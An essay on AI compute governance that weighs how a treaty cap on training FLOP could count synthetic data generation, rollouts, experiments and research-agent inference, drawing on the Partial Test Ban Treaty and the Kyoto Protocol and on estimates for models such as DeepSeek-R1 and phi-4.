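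Negotiators could raise the total to 10^27 FLOP, enough to give a billion users the same service. But a developer could then shut the service down and use all 10^27 FLOP to train one model. No single total can meaningfully limit training and still leave enough compute for a popular service.

One option is to keep serving and training in separate buildings. The MIRI draft lets inspectors limit the connections between chips so that the chips can generate text but cannot take part in a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this restriction works even if the operator's account of its jobs is incomplete. Buildings with slow connections could then have a generous compute cap, or no cap, while all other buildings had a strict one. But chips in the serving buildings could still generate training data, and perhaps rollouts, so this arrangement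 has much of the same gap as the narrow count.

Inspectors may also become less able to distinguish training from inference reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can do so only while the two leave different traces on the hardware, and that those traces may converge. A cap on everything the chips do would still work if that happened.

Alongside the training cap of 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre proposes limiting the speed of inference to 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. He defines inference speed as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, he approximates this by the speed of the cluster it runs on, which inspectors could work out from the hardware.

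A system running at this limit would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days and 3.2 × 10^27 in a year, so the limit would do little to stop a developer from generating large amounts of training data. It would restrict service to customers less than a chip-time cap would, because a company could presumably run many separate copies of a model, each below the limit. But Keep the Future Human applies the limit to a whole system of connected models and software, so inspectors would have to decide when two clusters belong to the same system. If the copies exchange work through an ordinary network, that depends on what the software does, and inspectors could not apply the limit just by counting chips.

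The MIRI draft has provisions that could support a chip-time cap, though they serve other purposes. Inspectors may limit how many operations the chips perform per second, to tell permitted work from prohibited work. The United States and China could also agree to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile chips and then race ahead after leaving the treaty. A production limit would slow the growth of all uses of AI, whether or not inspectors could tell them apart.

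### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The main objection to a narrow count is that developers can see what it leaves out and move their work there. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and testing then moved underground. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as an agreement that worked within the limits of verification, although they are discussing which chip clusters to register first, not which FLOP to count.

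The negotiators had wanted a broader ban, but the talks, which began in 1955, repeatedly stalled over inspections, which the United States demanded and the Soviet Union regarded as a form of spying. Other countries can detect the radioactivity from an explosion in the open air, but Americans feared that the Soviets could cheat by testing in underground caverns, according to a Brooklyn College history of the period. In December 1962, according to the IAEA, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated that he might accept two or three inspections a year. Talks resumed in January and promptly deadlocked over the same issue.

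Leaving out underground tests removed most of the need for inspections. The three powers met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and signed the treaty on August 5. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 125 countries as parties.

The treaty did little to slow the superpowers' arms race, as the historian Richard Rhodes observes in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum. But it reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm. The US Environmental Protection Agency reports that most aboveground tests stopped after the treaty, though some other countries continued them. Rhodes adds that the treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because testing underground was much more expensive.

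A narrow compute cap would probably achieve less than the treaty did if developers moved their work in the same way. Fallout came mainly from the tests the treaty banned, so the ban reduced it even though the superpowers kept improving their weapons. The danger of AI comes from what the finished model can do, and uncounted data generation can contribute to that directly. In this respect, a compute cap is more like a limit on the arms race than a limit on fallout, and the treaty did least to limit the arms race.

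Even if a narrow count leaves out data generation, the cap still slows developers down when generating data is an expensive substitute for training, much as underground testing raised the cost of a weapons program. The cap mostly changes how developers build the same model if the substitute is cheap.

The treaty also prohibited underground tests from spreading radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, a condition other states could check without access to the test site. Testing finished models, as the MIRI draft allows, could serve a similar purpose in a compute treaty.

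The exemption for underground tests lasted much longer than the negotiations that produced it. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit the size of underground explosions but did not ban them. The United States strongly opposed a 1988 proposal by other states to extend the treaty to all tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The MIRI draft allows faster changes, because the technical body can revise definitions without reopening the whole agreement. But the United States and China can each veto a change, and either might do so if its developers had come to depend on work that the agreement did not count.

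## The case for a mixed ledger: declare, estimate or leave out

A broad definition includes every item that inspectors cannot confirm, while a narrow one excludes them all. Under a mixed ledger, negotiators would decide for each of these items whether to require a declaration, apply a default formula or leave it out.

*Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben and colleagues is the most detailed guide to such a compromise. They wrote it for the AI Act's reporting threshold, so several of their choices would need to change under a cap.

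### A test for what to count

Erben and colleagues presume that computation counts if it contributes directly to the final model's parameters. When a technique's status is unclear, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is about reuse, because a training signal that fits one half-trained model is of little use to anyone else.

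AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much compute the second question can add to the count. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Updating the program on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the updates would have recorded less than 0.2% of this compute. The test includes the searches because they depended on what the program had already learned.

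Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, is less clear. The table applies the two questions to the Tülu 405B example from the first section.

| Step | Updates the final parameters? | Depends on the model's current state? | Counted by Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models write answers | No | No | No |
| The partly trained model writes answers | No | Yes, on a plain reading | No |
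| Another model grades the answers | No | No | No |
| A frozen copy computes how likely it was to write each answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model trains on pairs of answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is awkward because Erben and colleagues class these answers as reusable, but they do count rollouts in reinforcement learning, which are also answers that a partly trained model writes. The difference seems to be whether writing and training alternate in a loop or happen once, in sequence. A developer could save each large batch of rollouts to disk before training on it, and then argue that it was preparing a dataset.

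The answer makes little difference for Tülu. The two counted steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the model, and the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

The distinction matters much more for teacher models. When the 500-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example scores 2 trillion tokens for a student, the scoring takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count this compute, although the teacher's scores for a fixed text do not depend on the student. If the same teacher writes 2 trillion tokens of text for the student to read, it uses the same amount of compute, but they would leave it out. A cap would therefore give developers a reason to have the teacher write text, even if its scores taught the student better.

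The gap is bigger when a developer builds one model out of several existing ones. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of them, so a model built from ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could hide FLOP this way, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if anyone does. Parties to a cap should probably expect someone to try it, and count the sum from the start.

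The test helps sort ledger entries, but it is not enough to decide which to leave out, because reusable data can improve a model as much as tailored data can.

### The AI Act as counting by declaration

The AI Act, unlike Erben and colleagues, counts synthetic data generation. It does so in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides the reading of the binding articles. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore has to quantify work that outsiders cannot easily measure.

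A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and supply information to demonstrate this. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and hand over this information on request. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying incorrect or misleading information.

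Erben and colleagues would require two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size, to make reports harder to falsify. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to misreport its chips or running time as well as its parameters or training tokens, and make the two estimates agree. The regulator could calculate a third estimate from the energy used. It could also ask cloud companies what the developer rented, since they keep billing records.

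They acknowledge that comparing figures from the same company can expose a mistake or a careless lie, but not a consistent fraud. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to catch such a fraud. Cloud records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe. A determined developer could also split its work among several cloud companies. They think thorough verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

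The checks are even weaker for synthetic data. The two estimates describe a training run, but the data may have been generated months earlier, on other chips, with another company's model. An itemized report like the one Casper and colleagues propose would at least give a separate figure for data generation.

Dean and Larsen would have the company log individual jobs, marking the work that feeds into training and recording the chips, time, model and tokens for each piece of inference. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also pick around 30 of the projects it had classed as not adding capability, at random in proportion to the compute they used, and describe them. If mislabeled projects took 10% of those projects' compute, the chance that at least one would appear among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If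 they took 1%, the chance is about 26%. The auditor would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled.

They argue that further measures could keep the error around 6% even if companies were trying hard to cheat. That percentage presumably applies to all of a company's compute, which is usually much more than goes into any one model, so a 6% error in the total could be a large error in the count for a single model.

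Companies have started to declare some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's training compute would put it at some competitive disadvantage. If every developer had the same duty, at least none would face that disadvantage alone.

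### When an unconfirmed figure is still useful

A declaration that nobody can confirm today is useful if someone may be able to contradict it later. Suppose a developer declares that it used 10^23 FLOP to generate data for a model. Two years later, an engineer produces a log showing that a 500-billion-parameter model wrote 10^13 tokens for the training set. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the declared figure. If the log is genuine, it proves a breach, but only because the agreement covers data generation.

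The declaration has to be specific for this to work, because a vague entry such as "minor data preparation" is hard to contradict. A useful entry names the generating model, the dates and the facility, and gives the number of tokens the model wrote and the number the developer kept. A colleague, an invoice or a later audit could show any of these to be false.

More detail also means more people inside the company would notice a lie. Dean and Larsen expect that if misreporting carried real liability, chief executives and boards would start checking the figures to protect themselves. Even then, they think executives may lie, staff may conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and a company may find ways to improve the reported number without saying anything false.

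Declarations can also constrain one another. If the lines for a facility have to add up to its chip-time total, a developer that under-reports data generation by 10^25 FLOP has to add that compute to another line. If it adds the compute to serving customers, its customer traffic and revenue would have to match. When one company sells generated text to another, both have to declare it, so they would have to coordinate to make a false declaration consistent.

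Much of this is weaker between rival states. The EU can fine a company, and it has a directive that protects employees who report violations. A government that has secretly told its developers to understate a line will not fine them for it, and an engineer who speaks out there could go to prison. The rival state would depend on defectors and intelligence, which might produce nothing for years. By then the model would exist, so the declaration would help mainly by deterring governments from cheating.

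### A default formula for generated data

Instead of relying on the developer's total, the parties could calculate one from the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for each generated token. Developers usually throw some of the text away, so the number of tokens written is the number kept divided by the share kept. This gives

FLOP = 2 × generator parameters × tokens kept ÷ share kept

Suppose a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters generates 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of text, and the developer keeps a third of them, 5 × 10^12. At 10^12 FLOP per token, generating the text takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A formula that counted only the kept tokens would give a third of that, 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

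Inspectors with access to the training data can count the tokens that the developer kept but not the ones it deleted, which Erben and colleagues give as one reason not to count synthetic data at all. The same 5 × 10^12 tokens in the training set are consistent with every row here:

| Share kept | Tokens written | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 1 in 3 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
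| 1 in 10 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^26 |

The size of the generator is also hard to observe. If the developer says a model with 5 × 10^10 parameters wrote the text, every figure in the table falls by a factor of ten. The formula leaves out the compute for reading prompts and for grading. If the generator reads a 2,000-token document to write 1,000 tokens about it, the reading can take twice as much compute as the writing.

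Even the number of kept tokens cannot be established by observation alone. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains AI-written text, let alone which model wrote it, so a developer could label generated text as human. The parties could treat all text as generated unless the developer documents a human source, but that would be a heavy burden for anyone training on web pages.

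### Setting the default high

Negotiators could deliberately set a default higher than their best guess and let the developer argue it down with evidence. The AI Act's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP works similarly, since the provider may try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

Suppose the default assumes that developers keep one token in ten, and the cap is 10^26 FLOP. A developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and uses the generated data from the example above. The default adds 5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the cap. If the developer can show that it kept one token in three, the total is 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the cap. The developer therefore has a strong reason to save the discarded text and the logs. Inspectors could test some of those records by replay, re-running a sample of the work on other hardware.

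Developers will produce evidence only when it helps them. If the default assumes they kept one token in ten, those that kept more will contest it, while those that kept one in a hundred will accept it, and the ledger will show a tenth of the compute they used. If negotiators set the default at the average, the total across all developers will therefore be too low. They have to set it close to the most wasteful practice they think plausible. Setting it any higher would discourage data generation altogether, which some negotiators might want.

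A developer can easily show records of the tokens it admits to generating, but it is hard to prove that it generated no others. Accounting for every hour on a declared set of chips would be more convincing, because any further generation must then have happened on other chips.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries, used conservative estimates in a similar way. Each country reported an inventory of its own emissions. Countries couldn't measure every source directly, so for many sources they multiplied an observable quantity, such as the amount of coal burned, by a standard emission factor. Multiplying tokens by FLOP per token is the same kind of estimate.

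Experts from other countries reviewed each inventory. If an estimate was missing or did not follow the agreed methods, the country had a chance to correct it. If the country did not, the reviewers could substitute their own figure, called an adjustment. Adjustments had to be conservative, which meant erring high for the years the emissions target covered and low for the base year, usually 1990, because an inflated starting point would have made the target easier to meet. A country that disagreed could take the matter to the treaty's compliance committee.

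A compute agreement would have to be just as careful about whether an estimate errs high or low. A high figure for data generation is conservative when it counts against the cap, but a low one is conservative if inspectors subtract it from a facility's chip-time total to see how much compute was left for training. Suppose the total is 10^26 FLOP and data generation actually used 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who subtract the default of 5 × 10^25 would conclude that at most 5 × 10^25 went into training, when up to 8.5 × 10^25 could have.

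Kyoto had two advantages that a compute cap would lack. First, companies keep customs, tax and sales records of fuel for other reasons, whereas the only records of discarded tokens are those the developer decides to save. Second, the treaty did not limit the emissions of the two countries that now lead in AI. The United States did not ratify it, and China had no target because the treaty classed it as a developing country. Kyoto therefore does not show that either country would accept foreign experts replacing its figures.

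### Leaving a line out

Erben and colleagues would give minor activities an allowance of 20% of total training compute. The provider would only have to certify that these activities stay below that share, although the regulator could still demand figures for a particular technique. The 20% comes from the uncertainty in the total. The hardware estimate and the model-size estimate typically differ by a factor of 1.4, so their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is within a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, of each. Erben and colleagues rounded this 18% up to 20%, reasoning that there is little point in tracking anything smaller than the error in the total.

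This reasoning works less well for a cap. Measurement error can raise or lower the count, but an omission always lowers it. If a developer leaves out 20% of its true total, a model whose reported compute reaches a cap of 10^24 FLOP has used 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

Negotiators can correct for this by lowering the cap. If the omitted lines make up a share s of the total, a limit of (1 − s) × 10^24 on the counted lines caps the total at 10^24. With s at 20%, the limit is 8 × 10^23. The correction is exact only for a developer whose omitted share is 20%. A developer that does none of the omitted work loses a fifth of its allowance. One that raises the omitted share to 50% can reach a total of 1.6 × 10^24, and the only evidence about its omitted work would be its own certificate.

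So it is risky to omit a line just because it is small now. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. Soon afterward, they believed, DeepSeek put about 20% of R1's compute into post-training. They admit that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a shift. If a treaty had exempted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because of the 1% figure, developers could have used one of the most productive new methods without counting its compute toward the cap.

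Some lines are safe to omit, such as the one for the small operations that keep numbers in a useful range between large matrix multiplications. The multiplications make up nearly all the arithmetic in training, and a developer gains nothing by doing more of the small operations, so it cannot use them to hide training.

### How accurate the estimates are

The factor of 1.4 comes from 23 pairs of estimates in an Epoch AI database, for models whose developers published enough detail to apply both methods. The standard deviation was 0.68, so a twofold gap is not unusual. These developers had volunteered their figures and had little reason to mislead anyone. Even so, a run estimated at 8 × 10^23 FLOP by one method could easily be estimated at 1.1 × 10^24 by the other, which is above a 10^24 cap.

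Erben and colleagues would combine the two figures by taking their geometric mean. (Their annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which gives nearly the same result when the gap is this small.) Any average is a poor choice for a cap, because a developer can lower it by reducing just one figure. Halving one lowers the geometric mean by 29%. The parties could instead use the higher figure, or rely on the hardware figure, which inspectors are more likely to be able to check.

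People outside the company have to guess most of the inputs, so their estimates are much less accurate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison had already posted a correction from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison (2025), the company said that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

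A comment on backslashN's forum post shows how such an estimate can go wrong when several very different sets of assumptions fit the public evidence about equally well. The commenter had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's announcement, the commenter considered a model trained with a quarter of the compute. To make this fit the profit margins on serving the model, the commenter now guessed 16-bit arithmetic, about 25,000 H100s and 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion.

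The 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1 also seems too high. Epoch AI similarly estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training, but by DeepSeek's later figures it used only about 4% as many chip-hours. The share of FLOP was probably even lower, because chips tend to have lower utilization when they generate text.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

Erben and colleagues suggest checking declarations by estimating compute from what a model can do. An analyst plots the benchmark scores of past models against their training compute, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate the compute behind a new model's score. If the developer declared much less, the regulator investigates.

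But the curve reflects the algorithms of its time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by two-thirds each year, a curve based on models from two years ago would overstate a new model's compute by a factor of nine. Analysts could correct for this if the rate were steady, but it isn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models.

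Those models depart from the older curves because a little extra training can raise scores a great deal. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1-high is GPT-4o with additional reasoning training, which probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training. GPT-4o scored 50% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and o1-high scored 95%, though o1-high also uses more compute on each answer. An analyst using an older curve would wrongly infer a huge increase in training compute from that gain.

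Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The gains came from later training, so an analyst could not have inferred from the scores that pre-training had barely improved.

If inspectors relied on scores, they would tend to suspect whichever developer had the best algorithms. They would also have trouble proving that a developer had cheated. A developer that hid half its compute could credit its results to a secret method and would have a legitimate commercial reason not to reveal it. High scores can justify a closer look at the chips and records, but they are too weak as evidence to support a charge of exceeding the cap.

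### Choosing a treatment for each line

Whether to declare a line in the ledger, estimate it by formula or leave it out depends on how large the line could become, how easily a developer could move work into it, and whether anything observable tracks it.

| Line | Could it become large? | Can work move into it? | What tracks it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small operations between matrix multiplications | No | No | Chip time, but only as part of the total | Leave out |
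| Grading answers for preference training | Possibly | Yes | Very little | Declare |
| Generating training data | Yes | Yes | Tokens kept | High default, open to rebuttal |
| Buying data from another company | Yes | Yes | Invoices and the seller's ledger | Formula, checked against the seller's declaration |
| Discarded experiments | Yes | Yes, by calling a useful run a failure | Chip time, but only as part of the total | Declare, and reconcile with the chip-time total |

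A formula is usually the best option when inspectors can observe something that closely tracks a line in the ledger, because both sides can calculate the result. Kept tokens track data generation only loosely, so the default for that line has to be high.

If nothing tracks the line, its size matters more. Negotiators can leave out a small line that developers cannot expand, and lower the cap slightly if necessary. Developers could reasonably declare a large line that is hard to expand, since lying about it would gain them only a limited amount.

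None of the three treatments works well for a line that could become large, that developers can easily move work into, and whose size the other side cannot infer from anything it can observe. Requiring a declaration is probably the best option, because it at least makes evasion a violation, but most of the burden then falls on honest developers. The parties would have to limit such work another way, for instance by restricting the number of chips that could do it. Every line has this problem when the work runs on chips that the other side has never found.

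## How much compute a narrow count leaves out

A narrow count misses little as long as the work it leaves out uses a small share of training compute, as it did for the language models of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023. Much of the rest was probably fine-tuning, which a narrow count also includes because it changes parameters.

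Later models show a less uniform picture, as does one much older program:

| Model | Activity | Size | Does a narrow rule count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Searching for moves | About 540 times the updates | Disputed |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Supervised fine-tuning | About 1% of pre-training | Yes |
| phi-4 (2024) | Writing training data | About 25% of pre-training | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Post-training | First estimated at about 20%; DeepSeek's later figures imply about 5% of V3's chip-hours | Updates yes, rollouts disputed |

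The Llama figure is a rough estimate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues start from Meta's 9,000 fine-tuning steps and guess that each step used 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1.44 × 10^11 tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, fine-tuning used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pre-training. They took the batch size from pre-training, so if Meta used smaller batches for fine-tuning, the true share was lower.

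phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, is the clearest case of work that a narrow rule leaves out entirely. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote training material for it. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example, because its developers were known for using an unusually large fraction of synthetic data. But nothing about the technique keeps the share near 25%. By the usual formulas for generating and training,

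data generation ÷ training = (generator parameters × tokens written) ÷ (3 × student parameters × tokens trained on)

In the earlier example, a 500-billion-parameter teacher writes 2 trillion tokens for a 50-billion-parameter student. Generating this text takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on it, so a narrow rule would leave out 77% of the combined compute. The developer chooses the model sizes, the amount of text and how many times the student trains on it. If the student trained on the same text five times, generating the text would take two-thirds as much compute as the training.

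### Rollouts in 2026

Language models usually have a much lower ratio of generation compute to update compute than AlphaGo Zero's 540 to 1. A model that trains once on every token of its rollouts uses only a third as much compute to generate them as it does for the updates. To match AlphaGo Zero, it would have to generate about 1,600 tokens for each one it trained on. But a developer that had its model try each problem a thousand times and trained only on the best attempt would reach more than half of AlphaGo Zero's ratio.

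The treatment of rollouts also matters more when developers do more reinforcement learning. In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training (mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers) was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training would catch up with it in four to seven months. Reasoning training cannot keep growing that fast for long afterward, because once it is the larger part, a developer's total compute has to grow almost as fast.

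Post-training plausibly now uses about as much compute as pre-training for some leading models, but public figures for 2026 are scarce. Even for OpenAI's first reasoning models, from 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the model they started from. The three versions of Claude Sonnet improved with almost no change in pre-training loss, which is consistent with a larger role for post-training, but the scores don't measure how many FLOP it took.

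Suppose reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, and all of it goes to rollouts and updates. If the model trains on every token it generates, rollouts make up 12.5% of total training compute. If it generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, they make up 38%. A narrow rule that counts rollouts would include this compute, so the sentence missing from the MIRI draft may now matter more than any other detail of its definition.

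### Experiments and research agents

The largest omission from most counts is the compute a developer uses before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
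|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their IPO filings. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share is about 12%, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's research from the total.

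The OpenAI figure rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI took the spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, the biggest run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate is less than a quarter of the total, so the finding that most of the money went elsewhere holds across the whole range.

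These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably less lopsided. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. If final runs took 10% of the chip-hours at 40% utilization and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would still account for only 18% of the FLOP.

A narrow rule misses less than 80% of the compute behind a model, because most experiments train something and so are runs in their own right. Under the MIRI draft, each of these runs would have to stay within the limits and be reported if it passed 10^22 FLOP. A narrow rule does not add them to the final model's count, and even supporters of a broad rule disagree about whether to do that. It also places no limit on data generation and other inference, and none of the three companies' figures lists that compute separately.

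AI agents that do research are a newer source of that inference. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top of the range at $23,000. The agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Even if they write no training data, they contribute to the next model if they find a better training method. Aguirre's causal graph would include their computation, but a narrow rule would leave it out.

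This spending looks small for now. If a thousand researchers (a made-up number) each spent $2,400 a day all year, the bill would be $876 million, less than 2% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. OpenAI's own cost would be lower, because list prices presumably include a profit. But $2,400 is the median, and the heaviest users spend much more. If all thousand spent at the top rate, the bill would be $8.4 billion, or 17% of that commitment.

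The compute that a narrow count leaves out may not stay small. OpenAI reports that its research department's median use of the Codex coding agent, measured in tokens written, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, which means it doubled about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace in the value of the researchers' usage. Three more doublings would raise a 2% share of the budget to about 14% if the rest of the budget stayed the same.

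### What would change under a cap

These figures describe developers who had little reason to care how their compute was counted. A FLOP cost them the same whether it went into pre-training or data generation, so they could be expected to generate data only up to the point where more pre-training would have helped as much. A narrow cap would limit pre-training but not data generation, so a developer that had reached the limit would keep generating data for as long as the improvement to the model was worth the money. The uncounted share under such a cap would therefore probably be higher than today's figures.

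Money would not limit the largest companies much. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $50 billion buys about 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 36,000 times the MIRI draft's cap on training. The number of chips a treaty left running and the uses it allowed would limit them far more.

Suppose a developer has a 500-billion-parameter model from before the agreement. The developer gives the model 10 million problems, generates a thousand answers of 2,000 tokens to each, and trains on the best answer to each.

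| Step | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 10 billion answers | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^22 |

If the developer finishes writing the data before it starts training, it can call the writing data generation. The training is within the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, and a narrow rule would then count 0.3% of the computation. The FLOP limit would not prevent this method, though inspectors could still refuse to approve it.

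### How far uncounted work can replace training

Whether anyone would bother with such work depends on how much it improves a model. Most of the evidence comes from experiments up to 2024, and Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the researchers who ran them were not trying to measure compute savings.

Learning from a teacher can save a great deal of compute when the aim is to catch up with it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. The savings are smaller when the aim is to surpass the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research on reusing earlier agents in reinforcement learning, where the new agent needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old one, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

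A teacher trained under a treaty's cap is itself limited by the cap, so its students could be lower-compute copies of something the developer was already allowed to build. Developers would gain more from the older, bigger teachers that the MIRI draft lets people keep using.

Synthetic data also seems to work better for improving particular skills than for improving a model overall. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on good synthetic data raised its score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model a tenth of that size reached 63%. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But small models appear to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects, and Erben and colleagues think a model needs enough pre-training first. A developer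 probably could not replace most of its pre-training this way, though under a cap it would only need to replace the part above the limit.

The best-measured substitute for training compute is extra inference compute, used for example to have a model write many answers and pick one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Past that point, performance usually levels off. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where increasing inference compute by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6 can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. One likely reason is that a computer can often check a program or a numerical answer, so one good attempt among thousands is easy to find.

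Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would use this to avoid a threshold, because it makes every customer request more expensive. That objection is much weaker when the answers become training data, because the developer runs the thousand attempts once and customers then use a model that has learned from the best of them. However, the experiments measured the quality of the selected answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a model trained on them.

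The leveling-off may also come later than these estimates suggest, because most of them predate models trained specifically to reason at length. Pistillo and Villalobos expected OpenAI's o1 to make the trade between training and inference more relevant. The evidence for a large loophole is already fairly strong for mathematics and code, but much thinner for general ability. Nobody has run the experiment that negotiators would most want to see, in which a developer holds its counted compute fixed and uses as much uncounted compute as it likes.

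### Why a complete sum can still mislead

Even a total that included all of this compute would not reliably show what a model can do. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. Their example is again the step from GPT-4o to o1-high, which improved mathematics and also raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 48% to 77%. They believe using the same compute for more pre-training would barely have changed the result.

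Under a scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 10% more pre-training compute lowers a model's prediction error by only about 1.4%. That 10% is about the most that o1-high's extra training is likely to have taken. The comparison is not entirely fair, since o1-high also uses more compute on each answer, but the gap between its gains and those from more pre-training is large enough that a cap should account for it. Two models could each have a complete and honest total of 10^24 FLOP, and the one whose developer used a tenth of it for reasoning training could be much stronger.

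OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. A cap set at GPT-4.5's training compute would have allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

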